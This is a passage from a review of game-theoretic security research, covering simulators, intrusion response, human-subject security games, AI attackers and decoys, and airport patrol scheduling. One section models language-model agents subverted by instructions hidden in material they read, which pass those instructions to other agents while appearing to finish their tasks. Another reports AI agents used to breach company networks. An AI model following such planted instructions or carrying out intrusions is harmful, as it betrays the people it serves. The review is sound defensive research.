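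The program makes random choices because two attacks can behave identically in every situation it uses to describe them but very differently in others. Lanier and colleagues proved that any rule that makes no random choices and relies only on these descriptions and past payoffs can miss a devastating attack that resembles a harmless one.

They first tested the method on artificial games in which they could calculate the true equilibrium. In one, each policy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs. In the other, Colonel Blotto, each side divides five soldiers among three fields. The number of policies grew from three to fourteen per side over twelve rounds, and each method could buy 5% of the payoffs per round. Because these games are general-sum, exploitability here means the most that either side could gain by switching, as a fraction of the full range of payoffs. The results are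 averages over 16 runs:

| How the method chose payoffs | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| At random | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Simulate everything | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

On the hidden-quality game, the new method did at least as well as simulating every payoff, with a third as much simulation. The difference between the two results, 0.024 and 0.036, was not statistically significant. Simulating every payoff was clearly better on Colonel Blotto, whose equilibrium uses 12 of the 21 policies on each side. About 62% of the improvement over random choice came from predicting the missing payoffs and 38% from choosing which ones to simulate.

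The tests on cybersecurity simulators were much smaller. On CyGym, each side had six policies, and every method started with 25 of the 36 payoffs. Regret-weighted sampling reached its lowest exploitability with the first additional payoff it obtained, while the main competing methods needed most of the remaining eleven. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, every method that could obtain additional payoffs did about equally well, because the differences between policies were smaller than the random noise.

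Exploitability in these tests measures only how much a player could gain by switching to another policy in the same fixed pool. A low figure means that none of the six attacks in the pool does much better than the equilibrium attacker, but a newly trained attack might.

The method's guarantee also requires many simulator runs to be useful. In one of the paper's examples, with 30 policies per side and four runs per payoff, random noise alone makes the guaranteed limit about half the full range of payoffs. Reducing the limit to 0.05 takes about 512 runs per payoff.

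The mathematical bound from Lanier and colleagues depends on the size of the payoff errors, whatever their cause. They note that it also covers irrational players and wrong models, though they tested neither. If a security team knew how far the simulator's payoffs were from those on its own network, it could use the bound to put an upper limit on the harm from the difference, but the team cannot get that figure from the simulator itself.

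### A network of AI agents

Lanier and colleagues also extended CyGym to a network whose machines are AI agents built on language models. An attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, without having to break into a machine. The agent then pursues the attacker's goal as well as its own. It may still finish its assigned task, so nothing looks wrong, and it can pass the instructions to other agents through its output.

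The defender can audit an agent, give it fresh instructions, reset it or cut it off. An audit gives an uncertain signal, which is stronger when the attacker's goal is more valuable. Resetting an agent also erases the useful history of its work. The attacker cannot see resets, so he must probe the agents to learn which ones he still controls. Each side therefore lacks information the other has, as in poker, but the game is general-sum.

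With seven policies per side and 36 of 49 payoffs already known, regret-weighted sampling had to obtain one more payoff to reach its lowest exploitability, compared with four without the scoring rule. The game represents an agent mainly by whether the attacker has subverted it and how old its history is. The result is therefore evidence about how much work it takes to compute an equilibrium, not about how easily hidden instructions can subvert a particular language model.

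### The CAGE challenges

Most research on automated network defence trains a defender against pre-programmed attackers rather than computing an equilibrium. Much of it uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run by an international defence research programme. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three, two of which involved a small company network and the third a network of drones. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth, in which a team of defenders protects a larger company network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) adds language models to such a team.

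*Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that in an early version of the competition, each entry faced three attackers without knowing which one it was facing. The winner of the first challenge had trained a separate policy against each of two attackers and a third policy to choose between the first two. A defender that scores well against a few known attackers may do badly against others, just as the poker counter-strategies mostly lost to programs they were not designed for.

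In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used double oracle so that a defender also has to face attacks that target its own weaknesses. They extended the method so that several learning algorithms can supply the responses. This should make the test harder to pass, because one algorithm may find an attack that another misses.

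Training so many policies is slow. Palmer and colleagues sped it up with *potential-based reward shaping*, which CyGym also uses. In CyGym, the attacker gets quick feedback from a small bonus at each step when the share of compromised machines rises and a penalty when it falls. Over the whole contest, these bonuses and penalties cancel except for terms that depend on the start and the end, and with the right formula they don't change the best policy.

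Scores in these challenges can be misleading. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined the fourth challenge and its two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine's restoration, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. If an agent is still busy, the simulator drops any new order without giving an error, but still deducts the point for a restoration. This penalty made up 41% of KEEP's total loss and 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders. Most of the apparent difference in skill therefore came from how often they ordered restorations.

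Chance in training had an even larger effect. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, the average scores ranged from −190 to −317. They also built a more destructive attacker by changing the probabilities with which the standard one chose its actions and targets. Against this attacker, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. These results show that a score against one scripted attacker is a poor guide to the worst case, which double oracle and PSRO are designed to search for. They do not prove that either defender had adapted too closely to the standard attacker, because a more destructive one would hurt any defender.

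An earlier challenge, the second, also had problems. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in its simulator, including a decoy for one service that the program identified as a decoy for another. Some of these bugs probably influenced the strategies that defenders learned. A policy trained in a faulty simulator may well exploit the faults.

### Deciding when to respond to an intrusion

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler of KTH in Stockholm used a much simpler game and put more effort into making its numbers realistic. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), the defender decides only when to take each of seven measures, whose order is fixed from the least to the most disruptive. The first revokes user certificates, and the last blocks all outside traffic, which cuts off customers as well as the intruder. The attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to stop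 it.

This is an *optimal stopping* problem, in which the defender's only decision at each step is whether to act now or wait. Acting when there is no intrusion disrupts the service needlessly, while waiting during an intrusion causes a loss at every step. The defender sees only security alerts, which innocent users also trigger. The attacker is assumed to see everything, including her alerts and past actions. This assumption is pessimistic, but nobody knows how much a real intruder can see. Because the game is zero-sum, the minimax guarantee holds even against such a well-informed opponent.

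The defender keeps track of the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose she puts it at 10% when a burst of alerts arrives, and that bursts like this occur in 2% of quiet periods and 20% of periods with an intruder. Leaving aside the chance that an intrusion has only just begun, the new probability is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53

A second burst would raise it to about 0.92.

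Hammar and Stadler proved that the defender's best response to any given attacker is a set of thresholds, provided that heavier alerts are more likely during an intrusion. She takes each measure when the probability of an intrusion passes the threshold for it, and each threshold is at least as high as the one before. If her only two measures are revoking certificates, with a threshold of 0.4, and blocking all traffic, with a threshold of 0.9, she revokes certificates after the first burst and blocks all traffic after the second. The attacker's best response also has thresholds. He holds off or withdraws when the defender is likely enough to act.

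Because of this result, learning a best response means finding only seven numbers for the defender and fourteen for the attacker, whereas other methods would train a neural network with thousands. Hammar and Stadler use *fictitious self-play*, in which each side repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the other's past strategies and adds it to its own average. Fictitious self-play weights all past strategies equally, while PSRO solves a table to decide how much weight each should get. Their algorithm outperformed a leading alternative on this problem.

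The probabilities of different alerts come from an emulated network of 31 devices. The network includes web servers, databases and Snort, a widely used program that raises alerts about suspicious traffic. Automated clients use the services while an automated attacker scans the network, guesses passwords and exploits known flaws. Hammar and Stadler measured the alerts, trained the strategies in a fast simulator based on those measurements, then tested them on the emulated network. This takes much less time than training on the emulated network, which is more realistic but slower.

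The attacker chooses when to start and stop but follows a fixed plan in between, which limits how realistic the tests are. A real intruder who noticed that many alerts triggered a response could switch to methods that produce fewer. The alert probabilities and the thresholds would then be wrong.

### Defenders with a wrong model

Two years later, Hammar and Stadler worked with Tao Li and Quanyan Zhu on what happens when the defender's model is wrong. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Its purpose was destruction, but researchers first took it for ransomware and many organisations responded accordingly, which delayed an effective response.

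In their method, the defender starts with several possible models of the game and a probability for each. After each observation, she raises the probability of the models that predicted it well. She then looks a few steps ahead using her current beliefs, acts and repeats the process. Hammar and colleagues proved that, if the true situation stays the same, her beliefs settle on whichever listed models best fit the observations, even if the true model is not on her list.

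The resulting steady state is a variant of a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, in which each side acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit its observations as well as any model it considers. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because the best-fitting model may still be inaccurate. In one simulation, every attempt to compromise a server succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates between 0 and 80%, so her beliefs converged without reaching the true rate. In other simulations, her costs rose with the size of her error.

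The method took about 7 minutes to converge when the defender was choosing between two possible attackers, and more than three hours with four possible attackers and 192 possible versions of the network. Fictitious play took about 80 hours, but Hammar and colleagues caution that the methods solve different problems. When both sides only learned best responses to each other, their strategies cycled, as the guard's and attacker's did under regret matching.

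They also compared their adaptive method with Snort on an emulated network of 64 servers. Ordinary users triggered no alert 85% of the time in the first half of the test, but only 40% of the time in the second half. One version of Snort blocked traffic that raised high-priority alerts, and the other blocked traffic that raised medium-priority alerts. The adaptive method and the high-priority version were among the best at letting customers through. The adaptive method was also among the best at stopping the attacker, along with the medium-priority version.

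This result is useful because no fixed rule did well at both. But the defender's list contained only two alert patterns, the true one before the change and the true one after it, and the attacker attacked at every step, whatever the defender did. The emulated test therefore shows that the method can detect a change it was prepared for. Only the simulations provide evidence on defenders with no correct model on their list and on attackers who adapt.

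### From the simulator to a live network

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies automate their responses with written rules, such as isolating a machine when a known type of malware appears. A learned strategy has to beat these rules on a real network before an organisation has reason to switch, and none of the experiments above made that comparison.

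Emulation removes some of the doubt, because the software and the alerts are real. But the emulated attackers mostly use a short list of flaws made public between 2010 and 2017, and the emulated customers pick services at random. Real users have habits, so a detector that works on random traffic may do better or worse on theirs.

Live networks also change in size and layout. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, note that many learned defenders then need retraining, and propose a design that avoids this. An equilibrium strategy whose policies were trained on one layout has the same problem, and with PSRO the whole loop may have to run again.

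One clear advantage of equilibrium methods over training against a scripted attacker is that they look for the attacks that would hurt a particular defence most. Researchers could make this test much stronger by freezing a finished defence, moving it to an emulated network and training a new attacker against it there. The damage this attacker did would include the effects of simulator errors, which exploitability measured in the simulator leaves out.

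Hammar and Stadler suggest that their thresholds could be used to alert a human operator instead of triggering an automatic response. A security team could run the thresholds alongside its existing rules for several months and compare how early each raised the alarm and how often each raised a false one, without letting an untested strategy shut down the network.

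## Experiments with human and AI attackers

The attackers in the simulated networks were programs. Over the past fifteen years, researchers have also paid people to attack simulated targets, mainly to find out whether they make choices the way the theory assumes. None of these experiments used CFR, but several included the defender's maximin strategy, which CFR would find if someone gave it the defender's losses and treated the game as zero-sum. Those experiments therefore compare the kind of strategy a poker algorithm produces with strategies that account for human mistakes.

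### Pirates, doors and treasure

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, asked engineering students to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, which represented the terminals of Los Angeles airport. Pirates guarded three of the doors. Students could see how many points they and the pirates could gain or lose at each door. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and took home $13.09 on average. Before choosing a door, a student was shown either nothing about the pirates' habits, their positions in 5 earlier rounds, their positions in 20 earlier rounds, or the exact probability that each door was guarded. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games.

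A Stackelberg strategy assumes that the thief picks the best door for himself and breaks ties in the pirates' favour. In one game, the pirates' expected payoff from this strategy was 0.39 points. Only 5 of the 40 students who knew the exact probabilities chose the predicted door, and the pirates averaged −2.19. They lost more than 4.5 points on average when the thief chose either of two other doors, because the strategy assumed that nobody would choose them. The maximin strategy guaranteed at least −1.63 whichever door the thief chose, which was better than the pirates' average with the Stackelberg strategy.

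Pita and colleagues designed an alternative, COBRA, that allows for two human weaknesses. It assumes that the thief may choose any door within a set margin of his best one, and it prepares for whichever of these hurts the pirates most. It also allows for *anchoring*. People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely, and they give up this assumption slowly. COBRA represents the probability that the attacker perceives as

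*x*′ = α/*n* + (1 − α)*x*

where *x* is the true probability of a guard arrangement, *n* is the number of arrangements and α is the strength of the anchor.

In the two-target example, if α is 0.6 and the guard always stands at A, the attacker believes the guard is there 0.6/2 + 0.4 = 70% of the time. He values A at 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and B at only 0.7, so he strikes A and gains nothing, whereas an attacker who knows the truth strikes B and gains 1.

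In the game where the Stackelberg strategy averaged −2.19, the best version of COBRA in the main experiment averaged −0.33. Students who had not observed the guards behaved as if all arrangements were equally likely, and against them full anchoring (α = 1) gave the pirates their best result in all four games. To exploit this behavior, the pirates had to concentrate on a few doors, which worked badly when students knew the exact probabilities.

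The choice of games favoured COBRA, because Pita and colleagues picked three of the four for the reason that small mistakes by the thief could greatly reduce the pirates' payoff. In the one where such mistakes did the least harm, the Stackelberg strategy beat all its rivals in the main experiment when students knew the probabilities, though a version of COBRA tried afterwards did slightly better. The fourth game was zero-sum, so the Stackelberg and maximin strategies were the same and a thief's mistakes could only help the pirates. None of the alternatives beat that strategy when students knew the exact probabilities, but COBRA did significantly better when they had seen only five rounds.

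### Quantal response

COBRA treats every option inside its margin as possible and every option outside it as impossible. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *quantal response* model, published in 1995, is more gradual. The attacker can make any mistake, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If the defender covers target *t* with probability *x*ₜ, and the attacker gets *R*ₜ for a successful attack there and *P*ₜ for a failed one, his expected payoff is

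*U*ₜ = *x*ₜ*P*ₜ + (1 − *x*ₜ)*R*ₜ

and he attacks the target with probability

*q*ₜ = exp(λ*U*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(λ*U*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the targets. The precision parameter λ measures how closely he follows his own interest. At λ = 0 he chooses completely at random, and as λ grows he approaches a perfect best response.

In the two-target example, the attacker expects 3(1 − *p*) from A and *p* from B. With λ = 1, he strikes A with probability

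*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(4*p* − 3))

| Probability of covering A | Chance that he strikes A | Average loss if λ = 1 | Average loss if he is perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |

The best plan against this attacker covers A with probability 0.88. He still strikes A 37% of the time, although B would earn him more than twice as much. Compared with the equilibrium plan, this plan lowers the average loss by 0.06, but it would raise the loss by 0.13 against a perfectly rational attacker, who would strike B every time. The equilibrium plan is also better against an imperfect attacker once λ is above about 2.1, because he then strikes A less than a quarter of the time. The case for the new plan therefore depends on a reasonably good estimate of λ.

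In *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) built defences on this model and had 40 people attack them in a game much like the one with the pirates. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reported a larger study. At least 80 people played each game, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They received 50 cents, plus a cent for each point they won. They knew the exact probability of a guard at each gate, but learned whether their attacks had succeeded only at the end, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

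The quantal response strategies beat maximin in all seven games, the Stackelberg strategy in six and COBRA in five. The remaining differences were not statistically significant. The quantal response strategies also did better overall than strategies based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

These are averages over all the players. When Yang and colleagues looked at the defender's expected result against each player separately, maximin usually had the best worst case. An airport that faces very few attacks might reasonably care more about the worst case than the average.

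Another weakness of the quantal response strategy was that it put few guards on targets the model predicted people would avoid. In two further games, a successful attack on the least guarded gate caused heavy losses. More than 10% of players chose that gate, perhaps because it offered the best chance of success. When Yang and colleagues added this preference to the model, the new strategy gave the gate more cover and nobody attacked it. The US Coast Guard's port patrol system also used a quantal response model.

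### The case against fitting a model

The value of λ has to come from data on attackers, and security agencies usually have little. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that needs no such data. It assumes that the attacker will choose his best target but limits the damage if he does not. For every other target *t*, the defender's strategy must satisfy

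(defender's payoff at his best target) − (her payoff at *t*) ≤ β × (his payoff at his best target − his payoff at *t*)

With β = 1, if an attacker gives up one point by choosing the wrong target, the defender loses at most one extra point. Setting β to zero gives the same guarantee as maximin, and a very large β gives the Stackelberg strategy. In a zero-sum game with β = 1, this bound holds automatically, because the defender gains whatever the attacker gives up. Under MATCH, the guard in the two-target example would therefore keep to 0.75.

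Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against the quantal response strategy in 104 games with 363 people, far more than anyone had tried before. They selected 100 of these games to cover a wide range of differences between the two strategies. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100 and quantal response in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. A statistical test also rejected the quantal response model's predictions of how people would play in 83 of the 100 games.

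A wrong value of λ might explain MATCH's wins. Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the games that MATCH had won and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, so an estimate from one game was a poor guide to another. When they reran those games with the new values, MATCH still won eight and lost none, and the test rejected the quantal response model in all 15.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, thought the fault lay in the assumption that people weigh options by expected payoff. Their model, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the target's cover and the attacker's own reward and penalty there:

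*q*ₜ = exp(*w*₁*x*ₜ + *w*₂*R*ₜ + *w*₃*P*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*w*₁*x*ₛ + *w*₂*R*ₛ + *w*₃*P*ₛ)

The weights estimated from the choices of 33 people were −9.85 for cover, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, ten percentage points of extra cover deter an attacker as much as losing 2.7 points of reward, whatever the target is worth. For a player who calculated expected payoffs, the same extra cover would reduce the expected payoff by 2 points at a target with a reward of 10 and a penalty of −10, but by only 0.4 at one with a reward of 2 and a penalty of −2. A weighted sum is not a correct way to calculate expected payoff, but it matched people's behaviour much better. SUQR's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of 100 games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the formula did not improve it.

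This reversed the result against MATCH, with the SUQR strategy winning 13 of 22 games and losing one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same subjective utility function and a tuned value of β, SUQR's lead shrank to five wins against three. Much of the improvement therefore came from knowing how people weigh cover and reward, which a robust method can use too. The weights depended on the size of the game. With 24 targets and nine guards, SUQR beat MATCH by eight games to three using the old weights and by eleven to one using newly estimated weights.

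### Attackers who come back

All these experiments treated each attack as a separate event, but poachers and fraudsters return, remember what worked and see the defence change. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers in a park of 25 squares, where rangers protected nine squares at any time. About 38 people in each group played all five rounds, spread over two or three weeks, and earned an average of $7.60. The defender used maximin in the first round. After each round, the researchers fitted a model to the attacks so far and computed a new defence for the next.

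SUQR failed in the first round, where the fitted weight on cover was positive, implying that rangers attracted poachers. Kar and colleagues proved that the best response to such a poacher involves no randomness, so some squares would never be protected. They traced the problem to how players perceived probabilities, treating low and medium cover as lower than it was and high cover as higher. Correcting for this made the weight negative, as expected.

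Even with the correction, SUQR and two variants did significantly worse than maximin in round two. On one map of the park, the defender averaged −5.26 with SUQR and −0.18 with maximin. On another map, SUQR overtook maximin in round three and made up its earlier losses by round five, but the two variants never made up theirs.

More attacks of the same kind would not have helped much, because the first-round defence exposed players to only a few combinations of cover, animals and distance. The data therefore revealed little about how players would respond to other combinations, and each new defence moved rangers in ways that created combinations nobody had yet tested. A bank that changes its fraud checks faces the same problem, because its records describe how fraudsters responded to the old checks.

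The players also adapted. Among those whose attack had succeeded, 75% chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% of those whose attack had failed. Kar and colleagues built a model called SHARP that raises or lowers the appeal of each kind of target according to past successes, and estimates the appeal of untested kinds from similar ones. It relies less on these adjustments in the early rounds. SHARP did better than every other method in every round after the first. However, on the map where SUQR did badly, its lead over maximin in round two was small (−0.10 against −0.18).

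SHARP uses the total number of rounds to set the weight of the adjustments, which rises from a quarter after round one to full weight after round four. Real defenders do not know how many rounds there will be, so they would need another rule. In this experiment, the equilibrium-style strategy was a sound choice for a defender with little data, and only a model that accounted for how little data it had improved on that strategy from the start.

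### False warnings

On a computer network, a defender can influence attackers' choices by sending messages as well as by placing guards. In the insider-attack game, people play employees who try to steal data from company computers. Security staff can monitor only some of the computers, but any of them may display a warning, which is sometimes false.

A simplified version shows why false warnings can work. Suppose staff monitor a computer 40% of the time. An employee who steals gains 10 if nobody is watching and loses 10 if somebody is, while the company loses 10 for each successful theft. With no warnings, he gains an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 by stealing, so he always steals, and the company loses an average of 6.

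Now suppose staff are watching on 40 of every 100 occasions, and a warning appears on all 40 of those and on 40 of the other 60. Half of the warnings are true, so ignoring one earns the attacker nothing on average. If he withdraws whenever he sees a warning, he steals only on the 20 occasions without one, and the company's average loss falls from 6 to 2.

This scheme has a flaw because the employee has no reason to withdraw when warned. If he ignores every warning, he still averages 2, the same as if he obeys them, and the company is back to losing 6. The calculation assumes that he breaks this tie in the company's favour. The company could give him a reason to obey by reducing the false warnings from 40 to 30. He would then lose an average of 1.4 points by ignoring a warning, but the company would lose 3 instead of 2 even if he always obeyed.

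*Towards Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people faced a signalling scheme designed for perfectly rational attackers. The participants attacked far more often than the theory predicted. A likely reason is that they learned from experience. If half of all warnings are false, a quarter of the people who ignore their first two warnings will get away with it both times, and may conclude that every warning is a bluff.

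In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), the same group modelled the attacker with *instance-based learning*. The simulated attacker stores each past decision with its outcome and judges a new choice by recalling similar cases. He recalls recent cases more easily. The model can reproduce an individual's run of good or bad luck, which a single value of λ cannot. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used the model to adjust the rate of false warnings to each attacker.

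For the same game, Cooney and colleagues (2019) learned from data how often people obey warnings and computed a signalling scheme based on those rates. More people obeyed, and the defender did better than with the scheme designed for rational attackers. As with SUQR, describing human choices accurately improved the defence. The danger is also the same, since an attacker who learns how the company chooses its warnings can change his response to them.

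### Volunteers and professionals

Volunteers who risk a few cents on a web page differ from burglars or state hackers in skill, motive and what they stand to lose. Experimenters also tell volunteers the payoffs and, in most games, the exact probabilities, which a real attacker would have to work out. This may make volunteers look more rational than they would be in the field. But volunteers spend seconds or minutes on a decision that a professional might plan for months.

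The best evidence from the security games on whether expertise matters comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who repeated their 22 games with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. The experts were somewhat more rational, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online workers. These values imply that if one target offers a point more than another on average, experts choose it 2.5 times as often as the other, and online workers 2.2 times as often.

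The difference is modest, and the experts were still far from perfect. The SUQR strategy, with weights estimated from online workers, did better against the experts than the Stackelberg strategy in all 22 games, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Its lead over MATCH was six games to three, down from thirteen to one. Part of this decline may be due to the smaller number of players, which makes any difference harder to establish. SHARP also did better in a later test with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia.

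These experts knew about security but were playing a game with eight gates. The Tularosa study, by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, was much closer to real work. More than 130 professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses in their systems, attacked a test network. Some faced decoy machines, and the researchers told some that deception might be in use. The combination of decoys and this warning disrupted the attacks most, measured against a network with neither.

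This gives some support to the Stackelberg view that a defender can safely reveal her general strategy. Testers who knew about the decoys still had to work out which machines were real, and could waste time doubting genuine ones. But the study did not test whether an equilibrium calculation would place decoys better than an experienced administrator would.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a programme called ReSCIND that aims to identify attackers' cognitive biases and build defences that trigger them. Examples of these biases are loss aversion and reluctance to abandon an approach after spending hours on it. To use a bias in a game-theoretic model, a defender would need to know how much it changes the probability of each action, and whether the effect lasts once attackers know about it.

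Professional penetration testers still differ from criminals in what they risk by being detected. A tester works under contract and risks nothing if he trips an alarm. A thief may go to prison, while a state hacker working from abroad may lose only his access and some of his tools. Equally skilled attackers could therefore rationally treat the same suspicious machine quite differently.

### AI attackers

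Software agents built on language models now carry out attacks that used to need skilled people. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports a case in which one person used a leading AI model to breach a company's network in under ten hours, work that would have taken several people about two weeks. Such agents might be closer than people are to the tireless, calculating opponent assumed in the theory.

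So far, AI attackers appear easier to deceive than human ones. Chee describes research published by the security firm Horizon3 in June 2026, in which 21 AI models took the bait in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for human hackers. For some of the most advanced models, the rate was above 90%. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes this to training on public security material, which teaches models that a file of login details is valuable but little about how a particular company's network normally looks. Horizon3 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The comparison is fair only if the humans and the models had the same instructions and the same reasons to avoid detection.

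Taking the bait is not necessarily irrational either. Suppose a file of passwords is genuine with probability *h*. Opening it gains the attacker *V* if it is genuine and costs him *C* if it is a decoy that raises an alarm. He should open it when

*hV* > (1 − *h*)*C*

If *V* and *C* are both 10, he should open the file only if it is more likely than not to be genuine. If *C* is only 1, because he can start another attack within minutes of being caught, he should open it whenever *h* is above 9%. An AI agent whose instructions do not mention detection effectively has a *C* of zero, so it should open every file.

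An attacker that often falls for decoys may therefore have poor judgement, or may be choosing sensibly because it has little to lose. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the share of decoys and the penalty for an alarm, then measuring how much the model's choices change. They could then estimate λ for each model and compare it with the figures for online workers and intelligence experts.

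AI attackers are also better at some stages of an attack than at others. According to Chee, the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models in a study released in August 2026. All ten broke into the test system, but at least half had trouble consistently stealing login details and moving between machines. Quantal response would describe such an attacker badly because it uses one level of precision for every decision. A defender would do better to estimate the attacker's success separately at each stage, as in an attack graph.

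A defender who wants to model an opponent can collect far more data on an AI attacker than on a human one. An organisation has few records of attacks by any one human intruder, but its security team can run a publicly available AI model against a copy of its network thousands of times and measure how the model reacts to decoys in different places.

Attackers can also rehearse by running the same model against likely defences, keeping the prompts that work, and instructing it to treat convenient password files as possible traps. Antani warns that a capable attacker may recognise the deception, and advises organisations to keep patching their software and limiting access. Decoys tuned to this year's models may also fail against next year's. A defender can reduce this risk by limiting how much she could lose to a better attacker, as in safe exploitation. By that standard, a decoy that costs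 little and takes no protection away from real machines is a good bet, but moving monitoring staff away from a valuable server because current models rarely reach it is much riskier.

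## Patrol schedules and military planning tools put into use

Since 2007, several American security agencies have used game-theoretic software to decide where to send their officers. The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019), which announced the success of Pluribus, also mentions that the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Los Angeles Metro schedule patrols with the help of earlier Army-funded research. Unlike the work on poker, that research does not use CFR or self-play. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built the four best-known systems. They treat security as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker observes the defender's probabilities before acting, and solve it with standard optimisation methods. Tuomas Sandholm, who also worked on the poker programs, helped develop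 the theory of commitment and co-wrote a 2012 paper on the Metro patrols.

The scheduling systems are still relevant to the case for poker methods, because both produce probabilities for a defender to follow. A faster way of calculating these probabilities would be of little use if they did not help airport police. The poker technology itself was applied to military planning, where much less information is public.

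### Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport can't put a checkpoint on every road into the airport or a dog team in every terminal. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to choose which roads get checkpoints, and in November they began using it to assign dog teams to terminals. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe a game with several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists, each with its own payoffs and a set probability of appearing. Security experts estimated the payoffs, which depend on the damage an attacker could do using a given road and the chance of catching him there. Heavy traffic lowers that chance. The game is general-sum because an attacker may welcome the publicity even if the police catch him.

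The solver, DOBSS, looks for the best strategy to commit to. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability of checkpoint arrangement *i*, *p*ₗ the probability of attacker type *l*, and *R*ₗ(*i*, *j*) the police's payoff if that type attacks by road *j*. DOBSS chooses the probabilities *x*ᵢ that maximise

Σₗ *p*ₗ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *R*ₗ(*i*, *j*ₗ)

where *j*ₗ is the road that type *l* likes best once he knows those probabilities. Yes-or-no variables represent each type's choice, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a form that commercial software can solve. The largest game, for the dogs, had 784 arrangements and four attacker types with eight options each. DOBSS solved it within 80 seconds, while an older method did not finish in 20 minutes once there were more than two types.

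ARMOR then draws each schedule at random. Suppose the police have two checkpoints for roads A, B and C, and C matters least. ARMOR might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. A and B would each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C 30%. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint when they have fresh intelligence, but if they forbade one on C every day, anyone who noticed could use that road without being stopped there. The program therefore displays a warning when an override conflicts with the calculated odds.

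Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with ones that gave every arrangement the same probability. In one case with a single checkpoint, the police's expected payoff was −1.72 with ARMOR and −2.11 with equal probabilities. Three dog teams placed by ARMOR did better than six placed with equal probabilities. On Fridays, for example, the three teams had a payoff of 1.37 and the six had −1.47.

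With equal resources, ARMOR was bound to do at least as well, because DOBSS maximises the same payoff that Pita and colleagues used as the score. The result with half as many dogs is more informative, but it depends on the experts' payoffs being right and on attackers knowing the odds and responding perfectly.

The police's earlier practice was a weaker baseline for judging ARMOR than random choice. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police had kept one checkpoint in place all day and changed its location daily in a fixed, repeating sequence. An attacker who recorded the locations could have predicted the next one. ARMOR removed that pattern and moved checkpoints during the day. A larger budget also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once, so a simple comparison of results before and after 2007 would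 not separate the software's effect from that of the extra officers.

In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in one vehicle. Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate, although three of the seven stops ended without an arrest. Judging ARMOR's contribution would require the number of guns found per thousand cars under the old rota, but the police treat such figures as sensitive. Pita and colleagues were more careful about earlier arrests, noting that they did not come from a controlled experiment.

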